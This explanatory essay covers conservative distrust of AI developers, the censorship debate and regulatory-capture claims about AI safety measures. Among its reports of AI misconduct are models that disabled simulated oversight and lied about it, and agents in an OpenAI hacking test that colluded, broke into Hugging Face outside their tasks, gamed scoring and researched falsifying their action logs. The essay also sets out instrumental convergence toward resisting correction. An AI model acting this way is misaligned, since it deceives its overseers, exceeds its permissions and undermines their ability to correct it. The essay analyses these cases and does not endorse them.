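# Partisan distrust of AI developers and the political fate of AI safety measures

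## AI safety measures, loss of control and the divisions on the American right

Many American politicians and commentators on the right approach the danger of artificial intelligence by asking who builds it, what those people believe and what they stand to gain. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, worry first about whether anyone, whatever their beliefs, can keep a very capable AI system under control. This difference affects how people judge every safety measure, meaning any limit intended to prevent harm from AI. The same limit may seem sensible to someone worried about control and seem like a company imposing its politics through software to someone worried about the builders.

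In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the danger to fear from AI was George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. DeSoto, in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, quotes Sacks as finding the phrase "woke AI" too trivial for the problem. Sacks preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning systems that lie, distort answers and rewrite history for whoever holds power. The podcast's episode page, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), also includes the charge that certain AI companies follow a "regulatory capture playbook", in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. These two charges make up what can be called the developer-ideology frame, the claim that AI is dangerous mainly because of the beliefs or motives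 of the people who build it.

Researchers use the term "loss of control" for the risk that AI systems, whoever built them, act against human intentions and that people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term only for severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early years of computing.

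### How a chatbot gets its behavior

Developers train a chatbot rather than writing its answers by hand. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, and run it through billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, much of it from the internet. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant.

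In post-training, developers shape how the model answers and what it refuses. They may train it further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others, often based on human ratings. They then build the model into a product, sometimes with a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or replies, and set rules for how customers may use it.

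AI models can pick up political opinions during development. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points to the training text, which draws heavily on Reddit and Wikipedia, and to the evaluators whose ratings are used to adjust the model. An owner can also change a model's answers directly. In July 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day, the updated version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

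Musk's company could change one of Grok's answers overnight, a clear example for anyone who suspects that owners put their views into their models. Changing the model's whole outlook was evidently harder. When Brookings researchers gave Grok two political quizzes, it had moved to the right on one but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. The argument about control begins with this gap between what developers intend and what they get.

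### Three levels of safety measure

A trained refusal is part of the model itself. When the Brookings researchers gave Google's Gemini their political quizzes, it declined to answer no matter how often they asked. Developers use the same kind of training to make models refuse requests for help with a weapon.

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, including things the model is able to do. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a social conservative's account of the Trump coalition in The New Atlantis, mentions the best-known dispute over such limits, in which the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, clashed over how far AI may be used in war and in the surveillance of citizens.

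Law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds the company itself. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is not itself law, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that require assessment and mitigation (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

Distrust of developers is a stronger reason to oppose some of these limits than others. A company decides by itself what its model will refuse and what its customers may do, so a person who rejects the company's values has a reason to reject both decisions. A legislature makes law in public, and the law applies to companies that conservatives like as well as to those they dislike. Some conservatives who distrust developers therefore find legal limits the easiest kind to accept, while others object that the companies will write the law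 too.

### The case for putting loss of control first

People can accept this argument without thinking well of AI companies, because it starts from how training works. Developers reward behavior instead of specifying it, so they get whatever behavior earned the reward, which may differ from what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. It had learned to go to that spot, which had worked during training only because the coin was always there.

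A misplaced coin is harmless, but a much more capable system pursuing a wrong goal could be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A sufficiently goal-directed system would therefore tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, an idea known as instrumental convergence. This reasoning applies whatever the politics of the goal, since being switched off would frustrate a progressive objective as much as a conservative one. The damage may also be permanent. A developer can retrain a slanted chatbot, and its users can leave for a rival, but if a system successfully resists correction, its developers may not get another chance to fix it.

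The Orwellian danger that concerns Sacks depends on control working, since an AI that rewrites history for the people in power is doing what they want. If control fails, the builder's beliefs matter much less, because the builder cannot reliably pass them on to the system. But Sacks's concern about who holds power would become more pressing with better control, which would make a powerful system more obedient to its owner. The argument therefore supports working on control first, while still addressing who owns these systems.

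Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. The laboratory evidence up to 2025 was suggestive but thin. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about having done so. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies by the quality of their methods and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The studies showed some evidence of most of the dangerous traits the review looked for, but in artificial settings, and none scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

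In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep isolated, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to look for ways to trick the automated scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scoring worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was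 outside their assigned tasks, but they went ahead and also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

Ideology does not explain the agents' behavior, since they were trying to get a passing score and OpenAI had not asked for what they did. The setting was a hacking test, and the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so the episode falls well short of a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It comes closer to the looser definition that Uuk and colleagues use, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. The episode also makes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* outdated. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and found agents incapable of the sustained autonomous operation that loss of control would require, but these agents kept a joint project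 going for days.

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could redact confidential material, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The records were so long that the three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of them, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

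### What each faction wants from government

By September, populists were talking about such break-ins. At a debate in Dallas, Joe Allen, former "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, told a hard-right audience that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen dominated the evening. Allen's opponent, Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, presented AI as the latest in a series of American advances that included railroads and the 747, and blamed some of the complaints on Chinese "psyops".

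Lonsdale belongs to the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who want AI built quickly with little regulation. Its best-known figures are Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes it as the smallest camp on the right and says it occupies "the commanding heights" of the Trump administration. Its members expect AI to bring cures and rapid growth, and they believe that hesitation would hand the technology to China. They want government support for data centers, permissive rules, and preemption, which means federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state law. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that shape AI politics, adds that they believe regulation entrenches the dominant companies.

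The MAGA populists, supporters of Trump's movement who distrust large technology companies and often want AI restrained, see federal preemption of state AI laws as a gift to those companies. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity. Their demands include limits on data center construction and on children's access to chatbots, and freedom for the states to pass their own laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In the September 2026 edition of *The AI Factions*, Gage credits that result to a coalition that ran from Bannon and Hawley to the left-wing senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders.

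The quarrel between the two camps predates the dispute over AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes them at odds over skilled immigration. The populists do not speak for the White House. Humans First, a group led by a longtime Tea Party organizer that protests against data centers, presents itself as the voice of Trump's base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source who says that nobody in the group has "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

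Religious and family conservatives often vote with the populists on AI, but for different reasons. They worry about what the technology does to people, whom they regard as finite and in need of work, family and moral formation. The writer in The New Atlantis recalls chasing an investor down a hallway to ask what small businesses AI would create. The investor meant replacements for call centers, which left open what a single mother working in one would do instead. This camp wants law and custom to steer technology toward humane ends and to protect children first, but its proposals on jobs can be vague, as The American Conservative admits. Some thinkers in this camp stay out of policy altogether. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* discusses a statement from a mostly socially conservative group, convened by the think tank AEI, that sets regulatory debates aside in favor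 of philosophy.

Most elected Republicans belong to none of these groups. They generally favor business and dislike regulation, usually side with the tech right, and will make minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay more for their power. The lines between the groups are also unclear. The American Conservative describes Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative policy group, while Gage lists it as a pro-AI ally of the tech right's main election fund.

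AI safety advocates are a separate faction with few roots on the right. They think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they want binding rules on the leading developers now, with support from both parties. They disagree about how far to go, with some wanting to shut development down entirely, and about whether Anthropic is their best hope or a hypocrite. Anthropic also pays for much of the pro-safety side's election spending, which critics can cite as evidence of regulatory capture. According to Gage, "safety" means extinction risk to these advocates, child safety to the MAGA base, and regulatory capture in disguise to the tech right.

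The American right holds no single view of AI, and its politicians and commentators are a poor guide to its voters. In 2026 surveys, those voters trusted most AI companies more than Democrats did. People who worry about AI developers' ideology also disagree about what government should do. Sacks and Allen both start with the people who build AI, but they differ over whether to distrust companies or regulators more. Sacks fears that developers will use government to impose their views and shut out competitors, so he wants fewer rules and more open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Allen complains of "decisions made by billionaires" on which "we were not consulted", and told the Dallas audience that the only solution was for "big daddy gummint" to intervene.

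## The view that AI safety is political censorship

Sacks's warning about "Orwellian AI" is part of a wider argument that a few companies are coming to decide what billions of people may ask and what they will be told. A chatbot usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine returns a page of links for readers to choose from. Research cited by Brookings found that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click through to web pages. Company employees, whom the public did not choose and cannot watch at work, decide which requests the model should refuse, which opinions it should treat as mainstream and when it should add a warning.

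Conservatives add that the employees lean left. Federal donation records have for years shown staff at companies such as Google giving mostly to Democrats, though the records cover whole workforces and do not single out the people who write a model's rules. Even without conspiring, people who share the same assumptions may mistake a contested opinion for ordinary decency and train a model accordingly. Their choices are also hard to notice. Someone whose post is deleted by a social network can usually find out and complain, but when a developer trains a model to avoid an argument, there is no deleted post to complain about, and users may never learn that a different answer was possible. Calling the result "safety" makes a political choice look like an engineering one and makes anyone who objects seem to oppose safety itself.

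Not everyone who holds this view wants the government to correct models' answers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, concluded that most models lean center-left and can persuade people. Fox News' *The AI you use every day is biased* quotes the institute's analyst Matthew Burtell: "AI is persuasive and it also leans left." The institute asks companies to disclose their design choices, the values they prioritize, their tests for bias and any safety incidents, but it does not ask for control over their models' answers.

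Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than the argument itself. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had denied on four consecutive days that anyone had assassinated the activist Charlie Kirk, who was killed the previous September. The group counts this as bias, but a model that was trained only on text from before September 2025 and did not search the web would make the same mistake about any event that month.

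### The fight over social media

The suspicion that AI safety is political censorship grew out of content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions to remove, label or demote what users post. *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (2020) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2020, before ChatGPT existed, in which 90 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats said social media sites were likely to censor political viewpoints on purpose. The survey did not measure whether the sites actually did so.

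Four months later, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Twitter reversed the decision within days, and Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, later called the block a mistake. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, gave journalists including Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss access to its internal records. Their reports, known as the Twitter Files, described executives arguing over the laptop story, tools that limited how far some accounts' posts could spread, and frequent messages from the FBI flagging posts for review.

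Many conservatives read the files as proof that government and technology companies had worked together to silence them. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a longtime critic of efforts to ban disinformation, maintains that the details never supported claims of a vast collaboration. Republicans had made requests too. A House Judiciary Committee hearing record lists articles that Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, submitted in reply, including one from the conservative Washington Examiner headlined "Trump also tried to suppress free speech on Twitter". Those articles undercut the claim that only one party pressured the platforms, but they also make it harder to deny that officials pressure platforms at all.

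Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for such informal government efforts to get private companies to suppress or change speech. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials in 2022, accusing them of coercing platforms into removing or demoting posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge sided with the plaintiffs and barred many officials from such contacts with platforms, and an appeals court narrowed the order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*, according to SCOTUSblog's case page.

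The majority did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. "We begin—and end—with standing," Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote, as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court rules on government pressure*. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they had to connect particular officials to particular restrictions and show that the same thing was likely to happen again. Barrett found that they had not, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting some of this material before the officials got involved. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the pressure was unconstitutional.

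People on both sides often overstate what the Court decided in Murthy v. Missouri. *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri* (Calvert, 2024), an American Enterprise Institute commentary, stresses that the Court declined to address the substance of the jawboning claims, so the decision does not clear the Biden administration. Nor does it establish that there was a censorship program, although *Americans' Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court* (Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky, 2024) describes "coordinated censorship" as a settled fact. *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (Dorf on Law, 2024) points out that the justices divided on ideological lines even though the rule favors neither party in the long term, since a future Republican administration could also pressure platforms.

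House Republicans had meanwhile gathered their own evidence of White House pressure on technology companies. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) presents a staff report which concluded that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in direct response to White House criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to the committee in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressed his company to censor COVID-19 posts, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. These statements support the claim of pressure but are weaker evidence of coercion, because Zuckerberg also wrote that the final decisions were Meta's own. Companies also have a motive to tell a powerful committee what it wants to hear. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His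 Pressure* (2025) argues that Google did this in a later letter, which its lawyers worded so that Republicans would take it for a victory although it conceded very little.

### Whether uneven moderation was biased

Another complaint, besides pressure from officials, is that the companies themselves treat users unequally. Mosleh, Yang, Zaman, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024). They took 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one, and checked months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. The pro-Trump accounts were 4.4 times as likely to have been suspended.

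The same users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Because professional fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also tested ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republicans alone, and the gap remained each time. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries. A platform that applied a politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have suspended more conservatives than liberals.

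This is good evidence that a lopsided count of suspensions does not prove bias, but it does not show that Twitter was fair. The ratings apply to whole news sites, not individual posts, and the researchers could not see why Twitter suspended each account. A rule can also be slanted even when it is enforced neutrally, because someone has to choose which false claims to police. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule as officials and scientists began to take a laboratory origin more seriously. A user who lost a post under that rule had a reasonable complaint, even if Facebook applied it equally to everyone.

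Chatbots raise the same problem of interpretation. Fox News reported that when Google's Gemini was asked to assess all 100 senators, it named several Republicans as violating its hate speech policies and no Democrats. That result came from a single prompt, and it could reflect either a slanted model or a real difference in what the senators had said.

### From posts to chatbots

Marc Andreessen linked the fight over AI safety to the earlier one over social media moderation in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. Andreessen, who sat on Facebook's board, said he had a "front row seat" at the social media fight. He conceded that any platform will have some restrictions, since every country bans some content and nearly everyone agrees on banning child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argued that restrictions always expand, writing that "the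 slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a company has a system for removing even the worst material, he wrote, government agencies and activists demand that it remove more, and sympathetic people inside the company go along.

He said that the people who had run "trust and safety" at the social networks and the people promoting "AI alignment" came from the same coastal elite, and that they were bringing the same worries about hate speech and misinformation to AI. He gave no figures on their politics. He expected the stakes to be much higher with AI because it was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If schools, banks and offices all work through AI models, a rule about what the models may say affects far more than a rule about social media posts.

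Andreessen had part of this history backwards. He wrote that people worried about extinction had used the term "AI safety" and that people worried about social harms had brought in "alignment", but researchers worried about losing control of advanced AI were writing about alignment by 2014, years before chatbots had content rules. He was right that by 2023 companies were using the same vocabulary for both concerns. His slippery slope claim is also stronger than the record supports. Musk restored many banned accounts after buying Twitter, and in January 2025 Zuckerberg apologized for "too much censorship" while loosening Meta's rules. Platforms can loosen their restrictions, though in these cases it took a new owner and a change of president.

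Critics of "woke AI" got an example they had lacked when, in February 2024, Gemini responded to requests for pictures of historical figures with Black Founding Fathers, female popes and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Within days, Google stopped the model from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote in a company post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests.

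The episode confirmed that a company's social aims could lead its product to show users false pictures of history, and that nobody at Google had caught the problem before the launch. It does not show that Google set out to deceive anyone. The failure was of the same kind as the agent's with the misplaced coin, because a preference that made sense for a picture of a doctor applied just as strongly to a picture of a German soldier in 1943.

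Republicans in Congress were by then looking for government involvement as well. Representative Hageman's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* cites a February 2024 House report that accused university and nonprofit teams of using National Science Foundation grants to build AI tools to censor speech "at scale". These tools were meant to help people moderate posts, so the complaint differed from the one about chatbots' own answers. A Senate Commerce Committee document accused CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, of having turned from national security to censorship, and urged members of Congress to remember this when they considered creating AI agencies. At that point the suspicion had become a reason to vote against any AI regulation, including rules unrelated to speech.

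### Inquiries by Congress and the states

On March 13, 2025, Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression, to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, but not Musk's xAI. Jordan also wrote to Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia, which are not known for moderating speech.

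All 16 companies on the list had signed the Biden White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and 2024. They had promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber risks, to protect their systems against theft, and to prioritize research on harmful bias and discrimination. One agreement therefore covered both weapons and social harms, and signing it was enough to bring a company into a censorship inquiry.

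In November 2025 Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for information about the company's dealings with foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) describes Jordan's concern that measures against disinformation in the European Union, Britain and Brazil would limit what Americans could say on AI platforms. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that by March 2026 technology companies had handed over thousands of documents and messages exchanged with European officials. Letters went to ten companies that month, this time including xAI. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that they will take over the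 subpoena power from Jordan's party on January 3, 2027.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding ...". ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* argues that slanted answers may deceive consumers under state law because the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral. Bailey cited Trump's support for Israel as proof that the ranking was false. He demanded internal records on how the companies select and censor what goes into their models, and suggested that they could lose a federal protection for platforms that host other people's content.

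The theory is partly sound, because a company that promised neutrality while secretly training its chatbot to be partisan would be misleading its customers. A chatbot's ranking of presidents is poor evidence of such deception, since ranking them requires judgment. The libertarian magazine Reason observed that the chatbots had not suppressed anything Trump said. The chatbots had produced their own speech, and a state official was trying to change it.

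Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, whose author discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, quotes two legal scholars on the letters. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer investigation to change how a product talks about the president. The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator could not pressure insurers in order to punish the NRA's advocacy. Missouri had made much the same argument in *Murthy*, which Bailey's office helped lead. Evelyn Douek of Stanford doubted that the law would settle the matter, because companies may find it easier to appease an official than to fight a demand they could defeat in court.

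The same attorneys general objected to AI restraints on what they saw as political opinion, but they wanted stronger restraints where they saw children in danger. Late in 2025 a bipartisan coalition wrote to 13 AI companies about harm to vulnerable users. The letter asked for robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, lists Missouri, by then under Bailey's successor, among the signers, along with other Republican strongholds such as Alabama, Idaho and Wyoming. In June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman for allegedly concealing risks to children and teenagers. Sludge's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026) calls the case the first civil suit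 by a state against the company.

### Weapons and opinions

The comparison with content moderation is strongest inside the companies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which described the risks of its best model at the time, discusses stereotypes, disinformation, weapons, hacking and the possibility that models might seek power, all as safety challenges. Developers can use the same basic technique, rewarding a model for refusing, to stop it from describing a nerve agent or telling an ethnic joke. Some of the same people also worked in both fields. Dave Willner, who led trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023, had earlier helped write Facebook's rules on what users could post. An outsider who hears that a "safety team" has trained a model to refuse "harmful content" cannot tell from those words whether the team blocked instructions for poisoning someone or the expression of an opinion.

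The requests themselves are easier to tell apart. One check is to switch the political sides and see whether the model's behavior changes. In early 2023, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT writing an admiring poem about Joe Biden but declining to write one about Trump. The refusal therefore depended on politics, whether it came from a rule or from something the model had learned instead. A request for nerve agent instructions has no Republican or Democratic version. Refusing it also leaves the user free to hold and publish any opinion about chemical weapons or about the refusal itself.

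Andreessen's essay partly allows for this distinction. He accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, and agrees that building a biological weapon should remain a crime. He would rely on existing law and defensive uses of AI instead of restricting the technology. That is a disagreement about how best to prevent an attack, and someone can agree with him without believing that refusing to help with a weapon is censorship.

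Many requests fall between these cases. A question about vaccine side effects may come from a worried parent or from someone writing propaganda, and a developer who treats all such questions as dangerous will suppress legitimate debate. Biology raises another difficulty, because a crude filter may block both the politically controversial question of whether a virus escaped from a laboratory and the security-sensitive question of how to make a virus spread more easily. The slippery slope Andreessen describes is a real danger here, since a company that already has the staff and tools to refuse the second question can easily extend them to the first, and critics will press it to do so.

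The comparison to censorship does not apply to much of the work on loss of control. Isolating an agent from the internet, recording its actions and making sure that people can shut it down do not limit what a user may ask or say. Andreessen addresses loss of control separately, arguing that AI "doesn't want" anything and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to be alive to pursue a passing score. Someone could agree with everything Andreessen wrote about the thought police and still want OpenAI to contain its agents.

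### Musk's claim that "woke" training is dangerous

Musk goes further than Andreessen's essay by treating political training as a cause of catastrophe. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote on Twitter that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. The following April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to destroy humanity because it would want to understand the universe and people are an interesting part of it. Andreessen has since made a similar point. UnHerd quotes him describing the ultimate dystopia as a world in which an AI "programmed to lie" controls everything.

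The claim about lying is the more plausible half. If developers reward a model for saying things its own information contradicts, they may teach it a general rule that giving the approved answer matters more than giving the true one. People who supervise a powerful system need honest reports from it, above all about its own actions. Betley and colleagues found a related effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or extreme answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have generalized from the hidden harm to the user rather than from the bad code itself.

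Betley and colleagues did not test political training, and secretly sabotaging someone's program is very different from giving a cautious answer about gender. Much of what critics call woke is a choice of emphasis or a disputed moral judgment, which a model can express without contradicting anything it has learned. Musk's argument applies best to plain falsehoods, and it would apply equally to a conservative owner who trained a model to deny an inconvenient fact.

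The claim that a truth-seeking AI would be safe is much weaker. Accurate beliefs do not determine how a system will use them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to learn the truth about how their tests were scored. A system that found people interesting might prefer studying them to leaving them free.

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is an awkward example for him. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and praising Adolf Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. Bailey sent his letters about misleading chatbots the same week, and Platformer noted that he sent none to xAI.

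## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them

Many conservatives who regard AI safety as censorship also distrust AI companies' warnings about their own models, because they think the companies profit from the alarm. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Over the following year conservative commentators often repeated the charge, and some on the left made versions of it too.

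On this view, when a leading lab warns the public that AI may slip out of human control, alarmed legislators want rules. The lab helps write them because it knows more about the technology than the legislators do. The rules require risk assessments, outside audits and security teams, which cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay, but a startup with thirty employees may not be able to. Developers of open models cannot recall them or watch how people use them, so a rule requiring either would in practice forbid their release. Customers then have to buy from the few companies that gave the warnings.

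The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit, often by keeping newcomers out. A company can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that hurts its competitors, so this can happen without anyone lying.

Andreessen's 2023 essay borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between two kinds of people who support restrictions. During Prohibition, "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they could profit from selling liquor illegally. Andreessen thought both kinds supported restrictions on AI. Critics often accuse Anthropic of being both, a company that seeks profit and serves a creed called effective altruism. The two charges need separate tests, because evidence for one can count against the other. Amodei, for instance, was working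 on AI risk by 2016, five years before he had a company to protect, which makes him less like a bootlegger and more like a Baptist.

### The "panic" of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of systems might do. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading lab, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine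 hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted product liability to discipline the companies instead of a system of government approvals. Under product liability, a company can release what it likes but has to pay for the harm its defective products cause. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

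Sacks gave his fullest statement that week in an interview with Bloomberg, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He said that making a product safe was a company's basic duty, and that companies should not offer to do it in exchange for exemptions from antitrust law or liability, which felt to him like bargaining. He described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he agreed with Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that large AI companies should answer in court for unsafe products. He also called transparency and auditing standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the companies. Sacks opposed a coordinated slowdown and prior approval, but not all regulation.

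Conservative writers picked up Sacks's simplest point, which the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) put as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". Sacks went further and suggested that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had set off the new push for AI legislation, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). His economic argument does not depend on this claim.

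The point about permission is a good one, since Anthropic can slow down immediately if Amodei thinks it is moving dangerously fast. The labs answer that a company that slows down alone loses its lead to rivals that carry on, leaving the public no safer. This problem is real, and is why people want common rules for fishing and pollution, although the members of a cartel would make the same argument.

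### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the cartel charge to federal court in Northern California. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to are giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs place most of the coordination on September 12, when the other executives publicly agreed with Amodei, but trace its beginnings to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs called for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

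The same day, a Patriot Post column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel".

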